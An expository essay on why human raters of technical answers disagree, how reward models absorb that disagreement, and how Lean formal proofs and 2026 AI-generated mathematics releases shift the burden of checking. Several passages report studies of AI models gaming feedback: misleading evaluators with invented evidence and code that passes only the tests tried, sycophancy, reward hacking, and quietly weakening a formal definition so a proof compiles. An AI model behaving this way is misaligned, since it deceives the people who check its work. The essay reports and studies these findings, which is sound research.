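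Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from two other kinds of unreliable label. A constructed preference is one that a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording could reverse it. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding. They looked for examples in 44 cases from the PRISM dataset where the same person had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart on a scale from 1 to 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as artifacts. The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

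In one case, the chatbot only repeated the user's message, and the same rater gave the reply 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because they had not read it carefully the first time. In a second dataset, people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

It is hard to say how common such labels are. The 44 cases were all already inconsistent, so the share of non-attitudes among them doesn't apply to preference labels in general. The evidence comes from casual conversation and judgements of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the problem matters less for factual tasks.

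The same three problems could easily arise with technical answers. A rater who can follow neither of two proofs still has to choose one, and that choice is a non-attitude. A physicist who has seen the error in the skater answer may choose A after teaching beginners and B after marking exams, which would be a constructed preference. If a programmer thinks the task is to pick the shorter code, the resulting label is an artifact.

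The experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev supports part of this argument. Besides comparing answers directly, their raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a different order. The preference implied by a rater's scores matched that rater's choice in the direct comparison only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different raters agreed in the direct comparison (59 percent). Many of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, so outright reversals were much rarer, at about 12 percent.

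Raters also disagreed about different answers in the two formats. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. If the answers themselves were the main cause of disagreement, we would expect much more overlap. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that raters agree more when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time, although researchers often give higher agreement as a reason for collecting preferences.

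### Can two experts disagree without either being wrong?

Xu and colleagues argue that their specialists disagreed because people value completeness, accuracy and clarity differently, not because one of them had failed to evaluate the answers properly. They therefore consider it futile to ask for a single judgement of overall quality, and recommend judging these qualities separately.

This is true of the two physicists who both saw the error in the skater answer. They agree about the physics and what each answer contains, but the request doesn't specify how much a false remark should count against a good explanation. If the student had asked for an answer to copy into a textbook, both might have chosen B.

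This claim goes too far as a general statement about expert disagreement. The justifications show which qualities the specialists mentioned, but a specialist who doesn't mention an error may have missed it or thought it unimportant. Most of the conflicting verdicts in the *Open Proof Corpus* came from missed errors. A reader comparing two long answers has twice as much text to check as a reader grading one, and so has more chances to miss an error.

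OpenAI's summarisation project also suggests that people can resolve many of their disagreements. The researchers agreed on 65 to 80 percent of comparisons when they worked separately and on about 95 percent of those they discussed. One conversation could settle a disagreement caused by an overlooked fact, but it would be unlikely to settle a lasting difference in values. This evidence is only suggestive, because one person may have deferred to another, and the researchers may have discussed different comparisons from the ones they judged alone.

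A better test would be to point out the missed error and then ask for the choice again, as Inglis and colleagues did with the calculus argument. If a physicist who had overlooked the error about the skater's energy still preferred A after being shown it, Xu and colleagues would be right about that case.

Either way, the preference would not be a judgment about accuracy. A physicist can knowingly prefer an answer that contains a false statement, so even a unanimous preference for A would not show that the skater's energy stays the same.

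## What disagreeing labels do to a reward model

When a physicist chooses skater answer A, the label is the same whether they missed the false remark about energy or noticed it and forgave it. Developers fit a reward model to thousands of such labels, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in the fitting. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer end up in the scores, and training the language model can magnify them.

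### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model calculates the probability that one answer beats another as the logistic function of the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. If answer A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the model predicts that A will beat C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

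Fitting the model adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice of A raises A's score and lowers B's, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave B a higher probability of being chosen. The adjustments cancel out when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose it. If that share is s, A's fitted score minus B's is ln(s / (1 − s)).

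Most pairs of answers have only a few labels, but the reward model is a neural network that reads the question and the answer, so it also learns from similar pairs. If labelers keep preferring answers with headings, it will probably give a new answer with headings a higher score. The examples below therefore describe many pairs of the same type.

### Random mistakes shrink the gap

Suppose a correct answer should win 95 percent of comparisons with a wrong one, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94. Then suppose that 15 percent of the labels come out reversed at random, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. The correct answer now wins

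0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5 percent

of the time, and the gap falls to ln(0.815 / 0.185), or 1.48. The correct answer still has the higher score. Random reversals pull every winning probability towards 50 percent, but they cannot push it past 50 percent unless they affect more than half of the labels.

More labels therefore help, but a developer may need a lot of them. If a share η of the labels is reversed, the developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2η)² times as many labels to establish which of two closely matched answers is better. This is about twice as many when 15 percent are reversed and 25 times as many when 40 percent are.

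Large reward gaps also shrink more than small ones. Suppose careful raters would prefer a sound proof to one with a fatal error 99.9 percent of the time, and to one with a small slip 90 percent of the time. The gaps are 6.9 and 2.2. With 15 percent of labels reversed, they become 1.7 and 1.3. The reward model still ranks the proofs correctly, but it now scores the fatal error as only slightly worse than the slip, so better writing could more easily make up for the fatal error.

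According to Ghafouri and colleagues, averaging labels recovers a true signal only if raters understand the criterion in the same way, their views are stable, and the task records those views without systematic distortion.

### Mistakes that favour the same answer

Suppose that raters choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one 60 percent of the time. The fitted gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. The correct answer would still win a majority about a quarter of the time with 11 raters, but only about 2 percent of the time with 101 and practically never with 1,001. More labels of the same kind therefore make the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

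An overlooked error can have either effect, depending on how the raters who miss it choose. Suppose 40 percent of raters notice the error and choose the correct answer. If the other 60 percent choose at random, the correct answer wins 70 percent of the time. If they all choose the wrong answer because it is more polished, the correct answer wins only 40 percent of the time. The second case is plausible, because NVIDIA's technical raters mentioned coherence nearly as often as correctness.

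*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared these two kinds of error in a small secondary experiment. Some of the training labels contained random mistakes, and others contained the systematic mistakes of a weaker model, which the student model could easily imitate. The structure of the mistakes, and not only their number, had a major effect on what the student learned.

Training the language model can then turn a small gap in reward into a strong preference for one answer. Developers reward the model for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β). If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. The trained model then gives the polished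 wrong answer 98 percent of the time, although only 60 percent of raters preferred it. In the case with random reversals, the same calculation shows that the trained model almost always gives the correct answer.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user already believes, even when the user is wrong. If answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that don't, training initially pushes the model towards agreement. Such gaps in score were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, which developers can only do if they know about the bias.

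Correcting known biases may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model using examples of the behaviours a language model had exploited to raise its score. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. When the language model trained against it, its performance on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the behaviours it exploited were new.

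Reward models can also favor certain features of an answer more strongly than the people whose preferences they are meant to predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models of human preference chose the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 percent of the time. Across all the features tested, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. Some of the bias must therefore come from how these models are trained or from their other data, and better labels on the same pairs might not remove it.

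Raters' biases can also be temporary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. For instance, if a whole team compares long proofs at the end of the day, they might all lean towards the shorter proof in each pair.

### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers usually study noisy labels by reversing some of them at random. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, did this with two small language models and two preference datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. They fitted a reward model to the labels and used it to pick the best of 20 answers by the language model. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared that answer with the language model's default one. The table shows how often the chosen answer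 won:

| Language model and data | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen, conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Reversing the first 20 percent of labels usually did less damage than reversing the next 20 percent. The original labels also contained mistakes. If 20 percent of them were already wrong, reversing 40 percent of all labels at random would make 44 percent wrong, close to the 50 percent expected if labels were assigned at random. Three of the four reward models were still clearly useful with 40 percent of the labels reversed.

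The earlier study *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern. When the noise rate was below 30 percent, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise but did harm when the labels were completely random.

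*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured a reward model's accuracy directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. The model was right on 84.3 percent of pairs with the original training labels, 80.4 percent after random labels replaced a quarter of them, and 75.7 percent after they replaced half. Because a random label matches the original about half the time, replacing half of the labels reverses only about a quarter of them, so the model is less robust than it appears. Systematic shifts in how strongly the labels favoured an answer had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent.

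These experiments confirm that reward models tolerate random mistakes well, but they don't test polished wrong answers. The 2024 study compared three types of noise and found that they caused similar harm at the same noise rate. That finding may not extend to mistakes that consistently favour one feature of an answer. Win rates have another weakness, because GPT-5 may favour polished answers, as the raters do, and reward a model for the same mistakes. Wrong labels also harm training that relies on automatic checks, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise there.

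It is unclear how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Wang and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 40 percent, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 percent for Anthropic's 2022 data. If labelers made independent mistakes 39 percent of the time, two of them would choose opposite answers in almost half of comparisons. The students who relabeled part of that dataset chose opposite answers in only 19 percent. Either the original labelers were much less careful than the students, or the estimate counts some labels as noise even though many people would endorse them.

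### Removing suspect labels

A developer can also try to find and remove bad labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They trained language models on the cleaned data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to the preferences without a separate reward model.

The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models. It flagged a label when most of the committee scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. Yeh and Li tried both removing the flagged pairs and reversing their labels. Another reward model, which was not on the committee, then scored the trained models' answers:

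| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, but reversing their labels made the result worse on three. Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many began with a poor request, such as a greeting or a vague question, and had no good answer. Reversing the label can't fix such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

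Yeh and Li found that two cleaning methods that let the developer choose how much data to remove worked best when they removed 20 to 30 percent. This is only a rough guide, because on UltraFeedback the average score of one of these methods fell steadily as it removed more pairs and was always below the score without cleaning.

This kind of cleaning can make a shared error worse. Suppose the committee also scores the polished wrong answer higher. It will flag the 40 percent of labels that favour the correct answer, and removing them turns a 60 percent majority into unanimity. The evaluation might not reveal the problem, because it relies on another reward model and on GPT-4o, which may also score the wrong answer higher. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without true labels they cannot measure how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

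Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had a true measure of success, although they did not study language models. Fifty people compared each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. The researchers then trained the figure on 100 pairs chosen in different ways, and compared its performance with that of a figure trained on the task's real reward, which counts as 1:

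| Pairs used for training | Running | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Most agreement | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Least agreement | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The pairs with the least agreement were the worst choice for every task. But the pairs with the most agreement were no better than random ones for running, and worse for standing and walking. This may be because people agree most about easy pairs, which teach a model little about the difficult ones.

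### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

If a reward model shares its raters' weaknesses, a language model might learn to exploit those weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. People judged answers the models gave before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

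After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one question-answering setup, from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in the other, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence from the stories. They also wrote less readable programs that passed the few tests the evaluators tried but failed others. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and wrong ones misled people far less often.

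Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems when they tried to build on this work, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. Under these conditions, a language model can only learn to sound right. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

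They then repeated one of the three setups with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, instead of staying near 50. When they cut the story short again but kept the other changes, the model again learned little, so access to the full story made a large difference. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had truncated about a third of the problems.

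Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long source.

The reply reasonably describes some raters, such as a grader who cannot follow a research proof and judges it by how confident it sounds. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and the evidence doesn't support that. It supports the narrower claim that training rewards persuasion when neither the language model nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right from wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but it is still unclear how strong the effect is when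 raters can check most of the answers.

### Correcting for random reversals

Label smoothing is the simplest adjustment. The standard method treats each label as certain, while smoothing at 15 percent treats the chosen answer as 85 percent likely to be the better one. This keeps a single label from making the network extremely confident. But smoothing shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores, as reversed labels do, so it does not undo their effect. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it raised the reward models' average win rate only from 75.5 to 75.7 percent for Llama and from 63.9 to 65.0 percent for Qwen.

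Wang and colleagues propose estimating the original preferences from the reversed labels instead. If 15 percent of labels are reversed, an answer that should win with probability p will win with probability 0.15 + 0.7p. The correct answer in the first example won 81.5 percent of the time, so p is (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 95 percent. Their method makes this correction during fitting, so that the scores describe the preferences before the reversals. It raised the average win rates to 79.4 percent for Llama and 70.1 percent for Qwen.

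Applying both adjustments to the two worked cases shows what they can correct. The table gives the probability that the fitted model assigns to the correct answer being preferred:

| Adjustment | Random reversals | Polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 40% |
| Label smoothing at 15% | 72% | 43% |
| Correction for 15% reversed | 95% | 36% |
| Correction for 40% reversed | 100% | 0% |

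No adjustment changes which answer ranks higher. The correction restores the original 95 percent in the first case, but it makes the error worse in the second because it treats many of the minority's correct choices as accidental.

The last row matters because developers don't know the true noise rate. Wang and colleagues recommend a high setting and prove that overestimating the rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that everyone would choose the same answer without noise. If raters really are divided 60 to 40, a setting of 40 percent trains the reward model to give the majority answer a probability of 1.

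Some of a robust method's advantage may also come from something other than resistance to noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reversing 40 percent of labels reduced accuracy from 66.2 to 58.8 percent for a robust version of DPO, and from 63.5 to 55.3 percent for a version with label smoothing. The robust version was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell by nearly as much.

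### Giving each rater a reliability

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is, as Dawid and Skene did for categorical labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version that multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater. A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and a value of 0 means the rater chooses at random. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also allows negative values, for raters who usually choose the worse answer. If the gap is 2, raters with values of 1, 0 and −1 choose the better answer 88, 50 and 12 percent of the time.

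*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates scores and reliabilities together, so that careless raters count for little.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, this approach has to assume that most raters are reliable. Otherwise it could fit the labels with every score reversed, and a language model trained on those scores would be optimized for the opposite goal. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater, and must likewise assume that most comparisons are reliable.

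That assumption fails for the polished wrong answer. The 40 percent of raters who noticed the error repeatedly disagree with the majority, so the model assigns them low reliability and gives their correct labels less weight.

Developers need evidence from outside the disputed labels to correct an error that raters share. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small number of clean labels to correct a larger noisy set, and allows the noise rate to differ from one comparison to the next. This could work for technical answers if the clean labels came from people who had checked the answers carefully. A second set of labels from equally hurried raters would contain the same error.

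### Two kinds of tie

Suppose two proofs are equally good, and each rater picks one at random. Each proof wins half the time, so the fitted gap between their rewards is zero. Now suppose half the raters always prefer proof A because it is complete, and the other half always prefer proof B because it is short. Each proof still wins half the time, so the gap is again zero.

If each rater chooses once and cannot declare a tie, the labels for this pair would look the same in both cases, no matter how many were collected. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, because those with a firm preference would repeat their choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result that when raters have different preferences and only compare pairs, the distribution of those preferences cannot be inferred from the labels. Raters would have to rank three or more answers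 to make that possible.

Labels that record the strength of a preference also help. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict an average score for each answer and how widely opinions of it vary. They treated a difference of less than 0.5 between two answers as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference is zero in both of the cases above, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for the equally good proofs and 3 for the divisive ones. If the differences follow a normal distribution, raters would give these labels:

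| | Equally good | Divided opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 68% | 13% |
| Slight preference | 31% | 25% |
| Strong preference | Under 1% | 62% |

Standard reward models often score one response well above the other even when raters are sharply divided. In one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on combined labels, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better response, 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when raters agreed on a tie. A language model trained on such scores would learn to favour one side of a divided pair almost as firmly as if everyone agreed.

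Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could pick out the divisive pairs, using a measure that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while their new models scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The new models predicted people's choices about as accurately as the standard ones, so developers would lose little accuracy by using them. Even at 0.65, though, a model would miss many divisive pairs and wrongly flag many others.

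Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately. For technical answers, it might be better to send these pairs to an expert, since the raters may be divided because only some of them noticed an error. The predicted spread wouldn't show which raters were right.

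## What reduces disagreement, and what remains

Statistical corrections apply to labels that raters have already given. Developers can also change how raters produce labels, and the best change depends on why the raters disagree.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme | Different thresholds | Flaws that the scheme did not foresee |
| Second grader and adjudication | Overlooked errors | Errors that both graders miss |
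| Raters matched to topics | Missing background knowledge | Errors common among specialists |
| Separate scores for each quality | Accuracy mixed with other qualities | How much each quality should count |
| AI-assisted review | Overlooked and shared errors | False alarms, and errors the model shares |
| Formal proof | Overlooked errors and thresholds | Whether the statement means what its author intended |

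### Marking schemes and second graders

A marking scheme narrows threshold differences because its writer decides once how many points a flaw loses. If the scheme requires a justification for swapping a limit and an integral, both graders of the student's integral will deduct the same points, although one may still think this is unfair. The label "correct" then means "correct under this scheme", so developers should publish the scheme with the labels.

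Automated grading still requires someone to choose how strict to be. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a language model breaks a proof into small parts and checks each one. It then turns its objections into a verdict, using a level of strictness that the user describes in words. Someone preparing a paper for publication may want every ambiguity flagged, while a developer training a model may want to ignore the harmless ones.

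A second grader helps catch errors the first overlooked, but much less when both tend to miss the same ones, as in the trap example. Adjudication can then settle the cases where only one grader saw the error. The useful agreement rate is the one from before the graders confer, because agreement reached through discussion is not independent. For *FORMALTCS*, a benchmark built from 143 recent papers in theoretical computer science, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experts separately summarise each paper's main result and a third choose the better summary. This prevents either of the two from winning by persistence. They also updated the instructions to address recurring ambiguities, so that later raters would not have to settle them again.

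### Specialists and AI reviewers

A rater who knows the literature is less likely to fail a proof for citing a real theorem or pass one that cites an invented theorem. But First Proof's organisers found that such raters are scarce. Specialists in a narrow field have also often learned from the same books and papers, so matching raters to topics can replace errors of ignorance with shared errors. Letting raters mark the citations they could not check, and sending only those to a specialist, takes less of specialists' time.

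An AI reviewer can find errors that every human reviewer missed. In FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42 percent of problems that mathematicians had already checked. *Pseudo-Formalization* tested AI reviewers on 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems. With eight runs per proof, the reviewers caught about 90 percent of the wrong steps, whether they used the paper's method or were simply asked to find them.

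This procedure counts a step as wrong if any run flags it, so extra runs catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. If each run flagged 5 percent of correct proofs, independently of the other runs, eight runs would reject 34 percent of them.

Reviewers then have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, and the list may influence their judgment. A developer can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they open the list. The developer can also add a few objections known to be false. The share of these that reviewers accept measures how easily the list misleads them.

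### What Lean checks

A formal proof removes most of this work. In Lean, a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), explain that a small trusted program called the kernel then checks the proof. The proof can come from any source, including a language model, because the check does not depend on who wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a way around a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result.

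The false proof of a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ 3abc began by assuming that a ≥ b ≥ c, which covers only half of the possible orders. In Lean, its author would have to prove that the remaining orders follow from this one, and would get stuck. Lean rejects a proof with any missing step, however small, so two graders could not disagree about how serious the gap is.

The kernel is also a program and can contain mistakes. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel makes it less likely that such a bug will let a false proof through.

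### Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to judge whether that statement is the theorem they had in mind.

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it.

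A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because a proof may then compile. Taylor and colleagues warn that a language model asked to make a textbook exercise compile may quietly change its meaning. They give the example of Cauchy sequences, whose terms eventually get as close together as we like. A model could redefine "Cauchy" so that it applies to every sequence, which would make it trivial to prove that any given sequence is Cauchy.

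Careful mathematicians can make subtler mistakes. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe one from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres. The intended statement limits the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for every packing. A reader noticed that the project had proved a version where c could depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

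Some statements are too long to check at a glance. An AI system built by Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptions, and it treats the existence of a proof as the best evidence that the statement was right.

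That is good evidence against many mistakes. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false. But if one definition were so broad that it covered every group, the theorem would be trivially true and the proof would still compile.

### How well experts agree about meaning

The three judges in Taylor and colleagues' study agreed closely when they compared pairs of formal statements (Gwet's AC2 = 0.89). Both statements in each pair were already in Lean, and all the exercises came from an introductory analysis textbook, so the task was probably easier than comparing a research paper with code.

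The judges considered 108 of the 150 pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and corrected the other 11. Those 11 had already compiled and passed an equivalence check by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. While producing the translations, the system recorded 79 compilation errors and 154 failed equivalence checks, which suggests that preserving the meaning was harder than writing valid code.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement among five experts who had all published at leading conferences in the field. They also reported how often the experts had to make substantial changes to a draft by a language model:

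| Item | Experts agreed | AI drafts substantially revised |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the main claim | 86% | Experts wrote it |
| Theorem in ordinary language | 90% | Experts wrote it |
| Formal statement | Not reported | 31% |
| Formal proof | 93% | 15% |
| Proof sketch in ordinary language | Not reported | 13% |

The rates come from a subset of the items, and all five experts belonged to the research team. These rates are not directly comparable with the AC2 of 0.89, because AC2 is not a simple agreement rate. The missing figure for formal statements would be the most useful, since experts had to revise drafts of those statements about twice as often as drafts of the formal proofs.

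### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

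About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean would have caught a sign error that broke a proof. The withdrawals add little evidence for this because all three came from a single error, and a manuscript chosen at random had about a 55 percent chance of having no code.

Lean code also does not always cover a manuscript's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and a developer would be mistaken to label every manuscript with working code "correct".

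Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory. Compilation succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The release led some enthusiasts to call for formalising all mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

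### Has expert judgement become the bottleneck?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that making proofs easier to check shifts the work to checking what the theorems mean. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line has to understand its terms, and so also checks whether the theorem makes sense. When a computer checks the steps, somebody has to check the meaning separately.

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with accompanying Lean code. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI's model found the results and wrote the code. The proofs took up 379 times as much space as the statements, so a person checking the statements had relatively little to read. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written specially for them, instead of the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts have checked. A reader has to compare each new definition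 with its usual meaning. The release recorded its review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system did the reviewing.

Laboratories could produce proved results faster than specialists can check the formal statements. Suppose a field has ten specialists, each of whom can spare 40 hours a year for checking, and each statement takes 20 hours. Together they can check 20 statements a year. If a proved result costs $2,000 to produce, a laboratory with a million dollars can produce 500. If the cost falls to $1,000, it can produce 1,000, but the specialists can still check only 20 a year.

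Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can completely take over the specialists' task. Before a program can check that a formal statement matches a question, someone must write the question in formal language, and that version may not match the question either, so at some point a person has to decide whether a piece of code expresses an idea.

This argument is convincing, but it does not show how often a person has to make that decision. Wang and colleagues use a program that tries to prove that a new formal statement and an expert-checked one imply each other. Once the experts have approved one version, the program can compare any number of others with it. Shared definitions save work in the same way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes how mathematicians can now use AI to formalise their own papers, so the person who knows the intended theorem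 can check its formal statement. Each statement may therefore take less time.

#### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Mathematicians can use a group to build an algebra of operators, called a von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that different groups with two particular properties always produce different algebras. OpenAI's model constructed different groups with those properties that produce the same algebra.

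One required property is that every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form hgh⁻¹). Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked this property. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent mistake in the critique, which itself seemed to be machine-generated. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved and found no public record of a specialist who had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

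They contrast this with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and other mathematicians soon accepted the result.

The Connes case supports their argument less than they suggest. By their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. The kernel therefore checked that the groups have it, and only the other definitions, such as that of the algebra, needed a specialist. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026), a paper from the same month, treats OpenAI's groups as having both properties. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, refutes the conjecture with another pair of groups. Much of the public argument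 was about a question the computer had already settled, perhaps because few participants could read the code.

#### Is correctness what mathematicians value?

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, question whether formal correctness is the right goal. They oppose the Standard View, one version of which is Azzouni's account of proofs and derivations. They accept that mathematicians can generally formalise good proofs, but point out that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments mathematicians already accepted, so the fact that a proof can be formalised does not explain why it is valuable.

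Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that can tell mathematicians whether any statement is true. He thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. An incorrect proof can also be valuable. Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem was wrong, but Heawood used its method to prove that five colours are enough for any map.

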